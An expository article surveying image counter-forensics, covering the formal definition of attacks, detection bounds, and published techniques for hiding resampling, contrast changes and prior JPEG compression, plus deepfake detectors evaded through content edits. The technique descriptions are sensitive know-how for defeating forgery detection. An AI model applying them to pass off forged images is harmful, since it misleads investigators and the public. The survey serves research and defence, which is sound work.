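# Counter-forensics and deepfake detection: what attacks on image forensics predict for deepfakes that evade detectors by changing content

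## How image forensics works and what counts as an attack on it

Image forensics is the study of how a digital image was made, using the image itself as evidence. An analyst may want to know which camera took a photograph, whether someone edited it, or whether a generative model produced all of it. Counter-forensics, also called anti-forensics, is deliberate action to mislead that analysis. Researchers have published such attacks steadily since 2007. Most of the attacks remove or forge the statistical regularities that would reveal how an image was made or edited, without changing what the image shows.

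Some newer attacks on deepfake detectors (programs that try to recognise synthetic or manipulated pictures, often of faces) change the content of the picture. The attacker gives a synthetic face a smile, lipstick or a different skin tone, and the detector then classifies it as a real photograph. Whether past attacks that hid statistical traces can predict what happens when attackers change content depends on what a detector measures and on what researchers have agreed to count as an attack.

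### Traces and decisions

Al-Fehani and Al-Kuwari (2024), in *Recent Advances in Digital Image and Video Forensics, Anti-forensics and Counter Anti-forensics*, divide the field into active and passive methods. In active forensics, the camera inserts a watermark or digital signature as it takes the picture, which most cameras cannot do. Passive forensics relies only on what is already in the image, and counter-forensics developed mainly in response to it.

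An image carries traces, which are statistical regularities that a camera, an editing step or a generator leaves behind. A typical camera sensor records only one of three colours at each pixel. The camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, so neighbouring values depend on one another in a regular pattern. JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels and leaves small jumps where the blocks meet. Slight manufacturing differences give every sensor its own noise pattern. Because even an untouched photograph is full of traces, a missing camera trace can be as incriminating as an editing trace. A careful forger may therefore have to erase some traces and forge others.

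The standard formal account comes from Böhme and Kirchner's book chapter *Counter-Forensics* (2012), which treats forensics as classification. The analyst sorts an image's possible histories, meaning the ways it could have been made, into classes, in the simplest case "authentic" and "counterfeit". Each class has a likelihood function, which gives the probability of observing image I if its history belongs to that class. The analyst then runs a hypothesis test, dividing the likelihood of I under "counterfeit" by its likelihood under "authentic" and flagging the image if the ratio exceeds a threshold τ. The answer is a matter of probability because the same pixels could in principle have come from either kind of history.

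Two rates describe such a test. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic images that the detector flags. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of fake images that it flags. Lowering τ raises both. The probability that a flagged image is fake also depends on how common fakes are. If a detector with 90 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate tests 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake, it flags 90 fakes and 495 authentic images. Only about 15 percent of the flagged images are fake. A detector that does well on a benchmark with equal numbers of real and fake images can therefore be a poor basis for accusing someone when fakes are rare.

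### Generators and the detectors that look for them

Two kinds of image generator recur in this literature. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise that its developers have added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from noise and removes it step by step, often guided by a written description.

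A latent code is the compact list of numbers from which a generator builds an image. Similar codes usually give similar images, and in many generators, moving the code in a particular direction changes one recognisable attribute, such as age or expression, and leaves most others unchanged. An attacker who can change the code can therefore edit the image's content without editing pixels by hand.

Image generators also leave traces. Many enlarge a small internal grid into a full-size picture, and this upsampling leaves regular patterns in the relations between neighbouring pixels and in the image's frequency spectrum.

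With a hand-built detector, a person decides which trace to measure. For example, to test whether a certain camera took a picture, the analyst extracts the picture's noise and correlates it with the reference pattern of that camera's sensor. This reduces the whole image to one number, which the analyst compares with a threshold. Böhme and Kirchner call such a simplification an image model. They conclude that the more restricted the analyst's model is, the easier it is for a forger to evade, a pattern that recurs throughout the field's history.

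Developers train a learned detector on many images labelled real or fake, without choosing which traces it should use. The detector, a neural network, adjusts its internal measurements until it can separate the two groups. *EviDet* (2026), a paper on explainable detection, divides current work into three approaches. The first extracts low-level traces such as upsampling patterns. The second adapts large pre-trained vision models such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. The third combines low-level traces with an analysis of what the picture shows. The paper also repeats a warning that high accuracy on some benchmarks may come mostly from bias in content or file format and depend little on how the images were made. For example, if most of the real images in a training set are street scenes and most of the fakes are portraits, a network can score well by recognising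 portraits.

Reading content is sometimes useful, though. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) points out that some generators leave mainly faint low-level traces, while others produce scenes with plain inconsistencies. A detector that ignored content would miss those inconsistencies.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a 2026 review by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, reports detectors' accuracy on a benchmark that tests unfamiliar generators separately from unfamiliar kinds of content. SAFE, a 2025 detector that relies on how images behave under transformations, scored 88.4 percent on unfamiliar generators and 58.6 percent on unfamiliar content. On the same comparison, CoDA, a 2026 detector that uses colour statistics, fell from 91.0 to 77.7 percent, and CNNSpot, an early detector, fell from 66.8 to 50.4. UnivFD lost only six points, from 77.2 to 71.2, even though it is built on CLIP, whose training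 ties its features to what a picture shows. A detector's design is evidently a poor guide to how much content affects it. These figures compare collections of images with different subjects, so measuring the effect of deliberately altering one face would take a different experiment.

### The definition of an attack

Böhme and Kirchner define a forensic algorithm as vulnerable to attack if, for a given image I, some processing step produces an image J = attack(I) on which the algorithm reaches a different decision, so that decide(J) ≠ decide(I). Their semantic constraint requires I and J to have the same meaning. Their computational constraint requires an attacker to have a non-negligible chance of finding the attack within some limit on computing effort, which excludes evasive images that only an astronomically long search would find.

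Without the semantic constraint, a forger could satisfy the definition against any detector by discarding the forgery and submitting a genuine, unrelated photograph, which the detector would correctly classify as authentic.

Defining "means the same" is harder, and Böhme and Kirchner admit that they work around the difficulty. They assume a function dist that measures how far an image is from a real or imaginary scene N. Images I and J are equivalent if |dist(I, N) − dist(J, N)| < d for some scene N, where d is a threshold. Read literally, this is far too broad, because a portrait and a landscape may be equally far from some third scene. It makes more sense to fix N as the scene that the picture purports to show, and their definition of authenticity does tie equivalence to a particular scene. They leave the threshold d open. It has to suit the quality of the poorer image, and they write that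 whether a processed picture counts as counterfeit depends on context and established habits.

In their typical example, a forger first changes the meaning of an authentic photograph, say by pasting in a person who was not there. This forgery is detectable, so the forger then applies the counter-forensic attack itself, which hides the traces of the pasting without changing the new scene. The semantic constraint applies only to this second step.

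On a strict reading, the definition excludes attacks that evade a detector by changing an image's meaning. For example, a detector might flag a synthetic face with a neutral expression but pass the same face with a smile. Adding the smile evades the detector, but it also changes what the picture shows.

How much this matters depends on what the forger wanted. Someone who needs a profile picture of a person who does not exist can use any plausible face, smiling or not. Someone faking a photograph of a minister accepting an envelope can change the minister's expression but has to keep the minister and the envelope. In both cases the picture must still show certain things, but this requirement is weaker than the full equivalence that Böhme and Kirchner asked for. Any study of content-changing attacks needs some such weaker requirement, because without one an authentic photograph of a tree would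 count as a successful attack.

A forger with a generator may produce an evasive picture directly, without first making a detectable version. Böhme and Kirchner's 2012 account already covers this case, which they call an integrated attack. They note that one can always imagine the detectable forgery that the process skipped, and treat the attack as a step from that imagined picture to the one the forger made. For a smiling deepfake, their definition applies unchanged if a detectable deepfake with the same face and smile could exist. If every detectable counterpart lacks the smile, the attack again fails to meet the semantic constraint.

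### Kinds of attack

A forger applies a post-processing attack to a finished forgery. An integrated attack instead replaces part of the process that creates the image, so it requires deeper knowledge of that process. For example, modified camera firmware can keep device-specific traces out of the images the camera produces.

Böhme and Kirchner also distinguish a detector's robustness, which is its reliability under legitimate processing, from its security, which is its reliability when someone has deliberately concealed illegitimate processing. What counts as legitimate depends on the situation. Web publishers routinely shrink and compress pictures, while a glossy magazine may accept colour correction but refuse any loss of quality. A judge in a traffic case may accept compressed photographs that a driver emailed to an insurer, but if the driver claims that the files are the camera's raw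 originals, traces of compression become evidence against the claim.

A detector that isn't robust cannot be secure, because a forger can defeat it with ordinary processing. But robustness does not guarantee security, because someone who knows what a detector measures may be able to defeat it even if the detector works after every common kind of compression.

Robustness alone remains a problem. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026), the report of a competition that tested detectors under 36 types of image transformation, calls the lack of robustness a "fundamental and persistent limitation" of existing detectors. In results that Jia and colleagues compiled, DRCT, one of the stronger detectors, is 89.6 percent accurate overall but 64.3 percent accurate on pictures that have been digitised a second time. In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner called this route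 the analog hole, in which a forger reproduces a doctored picture outside the computer and captures it afresh. They conceded that it was a blind spot in their theory.

Their last distinction concerns how many detectors an attack is meant to fool. A targeted attack exploits the weaknesses of one algorithm. In a universal attack, the forger tries to maintain or restore as many of the image's statistical properties as possible, so that the forgery also evades tools the forger has never seen. Combining all the known targeted attacks does not generally produce a universal one, because each disturbs properties that the others repaired. In 2004, the forensic researchers Popescu and Farid conjectured that fooling every detector at once would become steadily harder as the number of tools grew. Böhme and Kirchner quote the conjecture and add that researchers still have to test it empirically.

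In 2012 they also found it "somewhat reassuring" that nobody had yet published an attack on forensic methods based on machine learning. By 2018 such attacks were common enough to need a classification. *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics* (Barni, Stamm and Tondi, 2018), a survey of the contest between forgers and analysts, classifies them by what the attacker knows.

An attacker with perfect knowledge has the complete detector, including its parameters. The attack is then an optimisation problem, which is to find, among the images the detector gets wrong, the one closest to the forgery. If the detector is a neural network, the attacker can follow the gradient, which shows how small changes to the input would affect the detector's score. Staying close to the forgery is how the attack meets the semantic constraint in practice. If the pixel changes are small enough, the meaning presumably survives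 without the attacker having to define it. An attack that adds lipstick can't rely on this, because the change is meant to be visible.

One option for an attacker with limited knowledge of the detector is to build a surrogate, filling the gaps with guesses or a home-made training set, and attack that instead. The attack is useful only if it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real detector. In 2018, Barni and colleagues judged that transfer was unreliable against older machine-learning methods, which are sensitive to differences between training sets, but worked well in many settings against deep networks.

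Attackers can also launder an image by applying ordinary processing, such as recompression, resizing or added noise, in the hope of removing the traces. This requires almost no knowledge of the detector, and the attacker can easily control how much the image degrades, but a heavily compressed file can no longer pass for an original.

The two works use these labels somewhat differently. Böhme and Kirchner discuss the early attacks on detectors of resizing and JPEG compression as targeted attacks, while Barni and colleagues class several of them as laundering because the attackers made little use of the detector's details. The works also define "universal" differently. Böhme and Kirchner call an attack universal if it aims to survive unknown tools of any sort. Barni and colleagues use the word for an attack in which the attacker knows which measurements the analyst uses and defeats every detector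 that relies on them. Universality in this second sense is a much weaker claim, and a result that supports it need not support the first.

Analysts usually respond with an adversary-aware detector, which they design or retrain to recognise a known attack. This often works because attacks often leave traces of their own. Barni and colleagues object that it assumes the attacker will keep attacking the old detector. If the attacker expects the retraining, they will adapt, and the analyst will adapt in turn. Some researchers have modelled this exchange as a game.

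### How well an attack could hide

Fooling one detector proves little about the next. Böhme and Kirchner therefore add a criterion that does not mention any particular detector. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the images that the forger wants to imitate, and P₁ the distribution of the images that the attack produces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

D(P₀ ‖ P₁) = Σ P₀(I) · log( P₀(I) / P₁(I) ),

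where the sum runs over all possible images. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. An attack is ε-reliable if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly reliable if ε is zero, in which case examining the image gives the analyst no information at all. Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files, has a closely related criterion.

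A value of ε is hard to interpret until we convert it into error rates. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. The images that a detector flags are one such set, whose probability is the detector's true-positive rate under P₁ and its false-positive rate under P₀. The difference between these rates therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality (stated and proved in Canonne, 2022, *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*) bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence.

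Suppose an attack achieves a divergence of 0.02 nats. Half of that is 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so any detector's true-positive rate is at most 10 percentage points above its false-positive rate. An analyst who tolerates false alarms on 1 percent of authentic images can catch at most 11 percent of the forgeries.

That ceiling applies to a single image. For independent images the divergences add up, so 25 forgeries from the same source give a total of 0.5 nats, which allows a gap of up to 50 points. At 100 images the total is 2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the gap. An investigator who can collect a suspect's whole output is therefore in a much better position than one with a single image.

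Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, proved a related limit on the performance of robust detectors, meaning those whose answer almost always stays the same when random noise of a given size disturbs their internal representation of the image. They measured performance as the probability that a detector ranks a random fake above a random real image, where 0.5 is guessing. The upper bound on this probability falls as the detector has to tolerate more noise and as real and fake images become more alike. When they trained detectors on real and manipulated faces with increasing amounts of noise, the more tolerant detectors did perform worse. The noise was random, though, and a deliberate attack can do more damage than random noise of the same size.

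None of this lets a forger prove that a forgery is undetectable. Nobody knows the true distribution of authentic photographs, and good forgeries take too much work to produce in large samples, so nobody can calculate the divergence for a real attack. Forgers and investigators both work with simplified image models, and measuring only some features of an image can hide a difference between the distributions but never create one. A forgery that matches authentic images on every feature one detector uses may still differ on a feature that nobody has tried. Böhme and Kirchner therefore describe the contest as a competition for the best image model.

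Unlike the definition of an attack, the criterion does not distinguish between traces and content. P₀ and P₁ are distributions over whole images, so they reflect which scenes people photograph as well as how cameras and software process the images. A forger who removed every generator trace but gave all the fakes the same studio smile would still leave a measurable difference between P₀ and P₁. A forger can therefore also gain by choosing content for which real and fake images are hardest to tell apart.

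*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) gives a lower bound on how often a detector mistakes human-written essays for AI-written ones. Every student writes differently, so human writing has no single distribution, and the examiner does not know which student's habits to expect. For any subgroup of writers, the detector's false-positive rate is at least its recall minus the total variation distance between that subgroup's writing and the AI's.

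The same arithmetic holds for photographs. Suppose a forger makes only softly lit portraits with heavy make-up, and the distance between these fakes and real portraits of that kind is 0.05. A detector that catches 80 percent of the fakes must then flag at least 75 percent of those real portraits, however it is retrained. Retraining can help if the forger has only found a weakness in one network, but evasion rates alone don't show which case applies.

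## Hiding resized images and altered contrast

Someone who pastes a person into a photograph usually has to resize or rotate the figure to fit, then adjust its contrast to match the surroundings. Both steps leave traces. The first published counter-forensic attack, in 2007, targeted the detection of resizing, and another in 2010 targeted the detection of contrast changes. Analysts responded to both attacks, and researchers taking the forger's side then attacked some of those responses.

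### Why resizing leaves a periodic trace

To resize or rotate an image, software lays a new grid of pixels over the old one. Most of the new pixels fall between old ones, so the software interpolates, computing each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixels around it. Forensic researchers call the whole operation resampling.

Enlarging a row of three pixels with the values 10, 20 and 40 to five pixels by linear interpolation gives 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. The second and fourth pixels are exact averages of their neighbours. The third pixel is 20, while its neighbours average 22.5. In an image enlarged this way, every second pixel along a row can be predicted exactly from the pixels beside it, apart from rounding. Other scaling factors give longer cycles. At 105 percent, 21 new pixels cover the space of 20 old ones, so the alignment of the two grids and the interpolation weights repeat every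 21 pixels.

To find the pattern left by resampling, an analyst predicts every pixel from its neighbours with a fixed formula and records the errors. In a resampled image, the errors grow and shrink at regular intervals. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies, shows this pattern as sharp peaks. Böhme and Kirchner explain that the evidence adds up over many cycles, which reduces the influence of noise and the picture's content.

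In theory, a forger could avoid the pattern by using a better interpolation formula. The textbook choice is the sinc function, but it extends infinitely and images are finite, so it is slow and produces errors near the borders.

### The dual-path attack

In *Tamper Hiding*, Kirchner and Böhme (2007) disturbed the interpolation, and published larger tests in 2008. Their dual-path attack is integrated, meaning it replaces the ordinary resizing routine.

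The attack first separates the image into a smoothed version and its fine texture. A median filter produces the smoothed version by replacing each pixel with the middle value of the small square window around it. Subtracting the smoothed version from the original leaves the texture, or high-frequency component.

On the first path, the attack resamples the texture with jitter. For each new pixel, it randomly shifts the position at which it reads the old grid by a small amount. It draws the horizontal and vertical shifts separately from a Gaussian distribution, so the weights no longer repeat exactly from pixel to pixel.

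Jitter makes sharp edges look ragged, so the attack runs an edge detector on a conventionally resized copy of the image and weakens the jitter wherever it finds an edge. It adjusts vertical and horizontal shifts separately. Along a horizontal edge, such as a windowsill, it suppresses the vertical shifts, which a viewer would notice, but keeps the horizontal ones, because without them the periodic pattern would remain along the sill.

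The smooth part of the image takes the second path. The attack resizes the image in the ordinary way and then applies a median filter. A median is not a weighted sum of pixel values, so the filter breaks up the linear relations that interpolation created. The filter also removes detail, but adding the jittered texture back restores some of it.

In one example, the peaks disappeared from the spectrum of an image enlarged to 105 percent. The remaining small, scattered local maxima resembled the original's spectrum but were not identical to it. The larger tests used up to 200 images and a detector that flagged 1 percent of untouched ones. The detector found ordinary rotation, enlargement and moderate shrinking very reliably. After the dual-path attack, it still found the processing in 10 to 20 percent of cases.

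A forger with a single picture might accept those odds. If the forger releases ten and their results are independent, the detector has a 65 to 89 percent chance of flagging at least one, compared with about 10 percent for ten untouched photographs. By Pinsker's inequality, the gap of 9 to 19 percentage points between the detection rate and the false-positive rate also implies a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at least 0.016 to 0.072 nats. The attack was therefore some way from perfectly reliable, even against the kind of detector it was designed to evade.

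It also cost some image quality. Researchers usually measure this by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values from 0 to 255 is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two versions of an image. The unit is the decibel, and a higher figure means a smaller difference. Kirchner and Böhme compared attacked images with conventionally resampled ones and averaged over 100 images. They measured 30 to 40 decibels for scaling, with more distortion when they shrank the image, and about 40 decibels for rotation at any angle. At 40 decibels the typical error is about 2.5 grey levels, and at 30 decibels it is about 8.

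### Detecting the median filter, and hiding it

In their 2012 chapter, Böhme and Kirchner suspected that the dual-path attack might leave new kinds of traces, and the median filter is an obvious source of them. For example, if five neighbouring pixels have the values 10, 14, 12, 11 and 13, a three-pixel median filter turns the middle three into 12, 12, 12. Neighbouring windows overlap, so they often share the same middle value, and the filtered image contains runs of equal pixels that an ordinary photograph would lack. *Camera Trace Erasing* (2020), a paper on removing the marks of a camera, calls this a "streaking artifact" and mentions it as a drawback of using the filter to hide resampling. The filter works the same way on every image, so an analyst can look for its trace whatever the picture shows.

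Detecting a plain median filter is a different task from detecting the dual-path attack. The attack filters only the smooth part of the image and then adds jittered texture, which may break up many of the runs. In 2012 Böhme and Kirchner knew of no research on how detectable the combination was. The original tests had not included an analyst looking for the filter or the jitter.

*Robust Resampling Detection in Digital Images* found that a forger could hide resampling well by resampling several times and applying a hybrid median filter, which combines the medians of differently shaped windows. The paper also proposed an improved resampling detector and reported that it was more robust against some targeted attacks. However, the attacks were designed to test the existing detectors, so the result does not show how well the improved detector would work against a forger who had studied it.

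Forgers can also use a median filter by itself to smooth away other traces, so they have a reason to hide it. Barni and colleagues describe hiding it through laundering or through an attack that the forger calculates from full knowledge of the detector. Analysts responded by designing new measurements to detect the attack's own traces and ran this second test alongside the first. Barni and colleagues fault both attackers and analysts for failing to look ahead, because people who design attacks usually ignore how analysts might respond.

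A later attack partly addresses this complaint. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kim and colleagues used a GAN to erase the traces of median filtering. The generator is trained to turn a filtered image into one that looks unfiltered. According to *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* (2018), its training objective has one term for how well its images fool the discriminator and two for image quality. The quality terms stand in for the semantic constraint, since they penalise the generator for damaging the picture.

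During training, the attack faces an opposing network that adapts to it, but the forger controls that network and decides when training stops. An analyst who later collects the restored images can train a different network on them, and the finished generator will not adapt to it.

Detectors can also differ greatly in what fools them. *Analysis of adversarial attacks against CNN-based image forgery detectors* compares four detectors, each of which recognised more than 99.5 percent of median-filtered images without an attack. The researchers then added adversarial noise calculated from a network's gradient. In one experiment, on images filtered with a seven-by-seven-pixel window, recall fell to 0 percent for one detector and 27 percent for another, while the other two stayed above 99 percent. With a three-by-three window, the first two fell to 0 and 10 percent, and the other two to 87 and 45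 percent.

An analyst who ran all four detectors and flagged every image that at least one of them flagged would have caught nearly every attacked image in the seven-by-seven case. This combination would wrongly flag at most 3.2 percent of unfiltered images, the sum of the four false-positive rates for that window. A forger who expected the combination would try to evade all four detectors.

### Gaps and peaks in the histogram

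A contrast change replaces each brightness value with another according to a fixed rule. A common rule is gamma correction,

f(x) = 255 · (x / 255)^γ,

where x is the old value, between 0 and 255, and γ sets the strength of the change. The software then rounds the result to a whole number. With γ = 0.8, some of the values work out as follows.

| Old value | Exact new value | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
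| 1 | 3.03 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.27 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 7 |
| 251 | 251.79 | 252 |
| 252 | 252.60 | 253 |
| 253 | 253.40 | 253 |

No old value maps to 4 or 6, so the image's histogram, which counts the pixels at each brightness value, has gaps there. Two old values map to 253, so it receives about twice as many pixels as the values beside it and forms a peak. Untouched photographs usually have smooth histograms. The early detectors applied a Fourier transform to the histogram and measured the high frequencies, which are strong when the counts jump up and down from one value to the next.

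Cao and colleagues attacked these detectors in *Anti-forensics of contrast enhancement in digital images* (2010). Their method finds the brightness values that would become gaps or peaks. Before rounding, it adds random noise, with a standard deviation of one grey level, to the pixels at those values and the values next to them. In the example above, about 25 percent of the pixels that started at 1 and 18 percent of those that started at 2 would land on 4, which fills the gap. Forgers can hide earlier JPEG compression with noise in much the same way.

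The test used 693 natural images and four strengths of gamma correction, from 0.5 to 2.0. At a false-positive rate of 10 percent, the detector caught every ordinary correction. It failed on images corrected with the attack, and at a false-positive rate of 5 percent it detected none of them. Böhme and Kirchner remark that real investigations might need a rate below 1 percent, which would make the forger's task even easier.

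However, if 5 percent of natural images have histograms jagged enough to trigger the detector and none of the attacked images do, the attacked histograms are on the whole too smooth. This gives an analyst only weak evidence about any single image.

The attack did little damage to the image. The PSNR between the images corrected with and without it was about 47.5 decibels, a typical error of about one grey level. One reason is that this integrated attack adds noise before rounding, so the noise and the rounding error partly cancel. A forger who receives an already corrected image has to estimate where the gaps and peaks are and add noise to rounded values, which gives slightly worse quality.

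According to *Dual-Domain Fusion Convolutional Neural Network for Contrast Enhancement Forensics* (2019), JPEG compression at medium or low quality also leaves gaps and peaks in an image's histogram, so the early detectors could not recognise contrast changes in these images. In 2014, Cao and colleagues published a test that looks for completely empty gaps, which contrast changes leave and compression does not. This test is more robust to compression, but like the earlier detectors it misses the noise attack, which leaves a smooth histogram with no empty gaps.

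### Counting pairs of pixels

A histogram doesn't record where pixels are. Shuffling all the pixels of a portrait would make it look like static but leave its histogram unchanged. Histograms are first-order statistics, which describe pixels one at a time, whereas second-order statistics describe pairs of pixels.

The standard example is the co-occurrence matrix, a table with a row and a column for every brightness value. The entry in row i and column j is the number of times a pixel of value i has a neighbour of value j. An ordinary contrast change leaves whole rows and columns empty. Noise can fill them, but a forger who repairs only the histogram matches each row's total but not how the entries are distributed within the row. For example, two neighbouring pixels that once had the same value may now differ because each received its own random noise.

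De Rosa, Fontani and colleagues (2015) built a detector on this matrix in *Second-Order Statistics Analysis to Cope With Contrast Enhancement Counter-Forensics*. They report that it is very effective against counter-forensic attacks and performs as well as the histogram methods when there is no attack. Two of them, Fontani and Barni, had helped to design a "universal" attack on histogram detectors in 2012. That attack's guarantee covers only detectors that rely on the histogram, not those that measure something else.

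Barni and colleagues classify this detector as intrinsically more secure because it uses a richer set of measurements and does not depend on the quirks of one attack. That describes the method fairly, but how much security the richer measurements provide depends on how well the detector works against a forger who takes them into account, and a second attack soon tested this.

Ravi, Subramanyam and Emmanuel, in *ACE*, designed an attack against first-order and second-order detectors together. Let X be the original image and φ(X) the same image after an ordinary contrast change. Their method looks for the image Y that minimises

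(w₁/2) · ‖Y − X‖² + (w₂/2) · ‖Y − φ(X)‖² + TV(Y).

The first term keeps Y close to the original image, and the second keeps it close to the contrast-enhanced version that the forger wants. TV, the total variation, is the sum of the absolute differences between each pixel and its neighbours, so the third term favours smooth images. Ravi and colleagues found that this term alone smoothed the image too much, so they kept the first. They chose the weights w₁ and w₂ by experiment. Because the method adjusts neighbouring pixels jointly, it can repair the statistics of pixel pairs as well as the histogram. In their illustration, it filled the empty rows and columns of the co-occurrence matrix and the gaps in the histogram.

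In a test on 5,000 images, the attack reduced the second-order detector's recall from 89 to 29 percent on gamma-corrected images and from 89 to 45 percent on images with histogram stretching, another kind of contrast change. The recall of a first-order detector that counts empty gaps fell from 96 to 0.3 percent on gamma-corrected images. The second-order detector wrongly flagged about 10 percent of untouched images, so even after the attack it was about three times as likely to flag a gamma-corrected image as an untouched one.

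Hiding from both detectors also degraded the images more. The average PSNR for gamma correction was 38 decibels, or a typical error of about three grey levels, compared with one grey level for the 2010 noise attack. The two experiments used different images and corrections, so the comparison is rough, but a forger who has to match more statistics would expect to change the image more.

Ravi and colleagues trained the second-order detector only on untouched images and images with ordinary contrast changes. They never retrained it on images made with their own attack, although they had thousands of them. Their figures therefore measure how well the attack works against a detector that hasn't been trained to recognize it. Analysts have since reported that they can detect images made with this attack well, in one case by combining the co-occurrence matrix with other measurements.

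### Neural networks on both sides

Researchers next used neural networks to learn the measurements. In *Robust Contrast Enhancement Forensics Using Pixel and Histogram Domain CNNs*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2018) trained one network on pixels and another on histograms. Both did much better than earlier detectors on images whose contrast had been changed but which had not been altered in other ways. If the image had been JPEG-compressed before the contrast change, or had undergone a counter-forensic attack, they did only about as well as earlier methods. *Dual-Domain Fusion Convolutional Neural Network for Contrast Enhancement Forensics* reports that other researchers fed the co-occurrence matrix itself into a small network. Its own design combines the pixel and histogram approaches.

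Attackers also began using machine learning. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Forensics of Image Contrast Enhancement Based on Generative Adversarial Network*, trained a GAN to hide contrast changes, as Kim and colleagues had done to hide median filtering.

The same researchers did much of this work on both attacks and detectors. Yao Zhao and Rongrong Ni co-wrote the papers on the 2010 noise attack, the 2014 detector that counts empty gaps, the 2018 networks and the 2021 GAN. The attackers therefore knew the detectors far better than most forgers would, so the published evasion rates may overstate what an ordinary forger could achieve.

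## Hiding earlier JPEG compression

Most photographs are already JPEG files when a forger opens them. Saving the edited picture as a JPEG compresses it a second time, so analysts treat double compression as a sign of editing. A forger who erases the traces of the first compression before saving can make the file look as if it had been compressed only once. Erasing these traces could also help someone pass off a compressed picture as a camera's raw original. Stamm and Liu published the best-known attack of this kind. Analysts published countermeasures within a year, and other researchers then designed new attacks to get around them.

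### What quantisation leaves behind

JPEG compression applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block of eight by eight pixels. The transform turns a block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from uniform brightness to fine detail. The software then quantises the coefficients, which means that it divides each coefficient y by a step q and stores only the rounded result,

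ỹ = round(y / q).

To display the picture, a program multiplies the stored number by the step q. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 23 becomes 2.3, is stored as 2 and returns as 20. Coefficients of 16 and 24 also return as 20. Each wave pattern has its own step, and lower quality settings use larger steps.

An analyst can test an uncompressed file for earlier compression by cutting it into the same blocks and recalculating the DCT. The analyst then plots a histogram of the coefficients for one wave pattern across all the blocks. If the photograph has never been compressed, the histogram is a smooth hump centred on zero. After compression with a step of 10, the histogram has peaks at multiples of 10 and gaps between them.

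The gaps still contain a few coefficients, because displaying a JPEG rounds every pixel to a whole number, which shifts the recalculated coefficients slightly off the exact multiples. If the rounding errors are independent, this shift has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so it rarely moves a coefficient far from its peak. Böhme and Kirchner report that the errors are typically too small to smooth out the gaps even when the step is 2.

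### Filling the gaps with noise

In *Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression*, Stamm and Liu (2011) attacked both the gaps in the histogram and the jumps at block edges. They had published early versions of these attacks with two colleagues in 2010.

To fill the gaps, they needed to know what the histogram had looked like before compression. In natural images, the coefficients for most wave patterns roughly follow a Laplace distribution,

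f(x) = (λ/2) · exp(−λ|x|),

which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides, faster when λ is large. The attack estimates λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the surviving peaks most probable.

The attack then spreads out each peak by adding noise. With a step of 10, every coefficient that decompresses to 20 was originally between 15 and 25, so the attack gives each one a random value in that range, drawn according to the Laplace curve. If λ is 0.1, about 62 percent of these values fall below 20. The coefficient for a block's average brightness does not follow a Laplace distribution, so the attack spreads its values evenly across the range.

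To hide the block edges, Stamm and his colleagues applied a median filter to the whole picture and added Gaussian noise. At quality settings of 70 and above, a three-by-three-pixel filter hid the edges from a detector better than two methods designed to make compressed pictures look better. A five-by-five filter with slightly more noise hid heavier compression, but the attack failed at a quality setting of 10. Nobody had checked whether a median-filtering detector would detect the attack. Böhme and Kirchner also recall that people hiding messages in JPEG files once tried to suppress block edges, and that analysts easily caught them by measuring the edges differently.

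In the main test of the noise attack, the researchers compressed 244 images, applied the attack and ran a detector from 2003 that estimates the quantisation steps. They counted an image as previously compressed if the detector estimated any step above 1. The detector still found compression in 4 percent of the images at quality 90, 7 percent at quality 70 and 18 percent at quality 50.

These figures lack a baseline. Böhme and Kirchner point out that the researchers reported neither how often the detector caught compressed images without the attack nor how often it flagged uncompressed images. Böhme and Kirchner expected the first rate to be close to 100 percent but had no good guess for the second.

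Fan, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *JPEG Anti-forensics Using Non-parametric DCT Quantization Noise Estimation and Natural Image Statistics*, later measured the detector's false-positive rate. The detector wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of 1,000 uncompressed images from the UCID collection. In BOSSBase, a collection of 10,000 uncompressed images in ten parts, it wrongly flagged 25 percent on average, with rates from 4.5 to 61.5 percent across the parts.

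Most of the mistaken estimates were steps of 3. Fan and colleagues found that the detector estimates a step of 3 instead of 1 whenever more than about 67 percent of the coefficients are multiples of 3. Zero is a multiple of 3, and smooth areas such as clear sky produce many coefficients at or near zero. A photograph's content can therefore trigger a detector that is supposed to measure only its compression history.

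If the 244 images resembled UCID, the detector was about eleven times as likely to flag an attacked image that had been compressed at quality 50 as an uncompressed one, but if they resembled BOSSBase, it flagged attacked images less often than uncompressed ones. Either way, the attack defeated the detector in most cases, and attackers had the advantage in 2010.

It is less clear how much the attacks reduced image quality. Böhme and Kirchner found only one PSNR figure for the noise attack, 41.6 decibels for a single example image, which corresponds to a typical error of about two grey levels. The original paper on hiding block edges gave no measure of quality.

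### Detecting the added noise

In 2011, Lai and Böhme found a weakness in how the attack estimates λ. Coarse quantisation can round every coefficient for a fine wave pattern to zero. A larger λ then always fits the data better, so λ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate and the attack has no distribution from which to draw its noise. Lai and Böhme built a detector for this failure. They then repaired the attack by filling in the missing estimates, and built a second detector that caught the repaired version.

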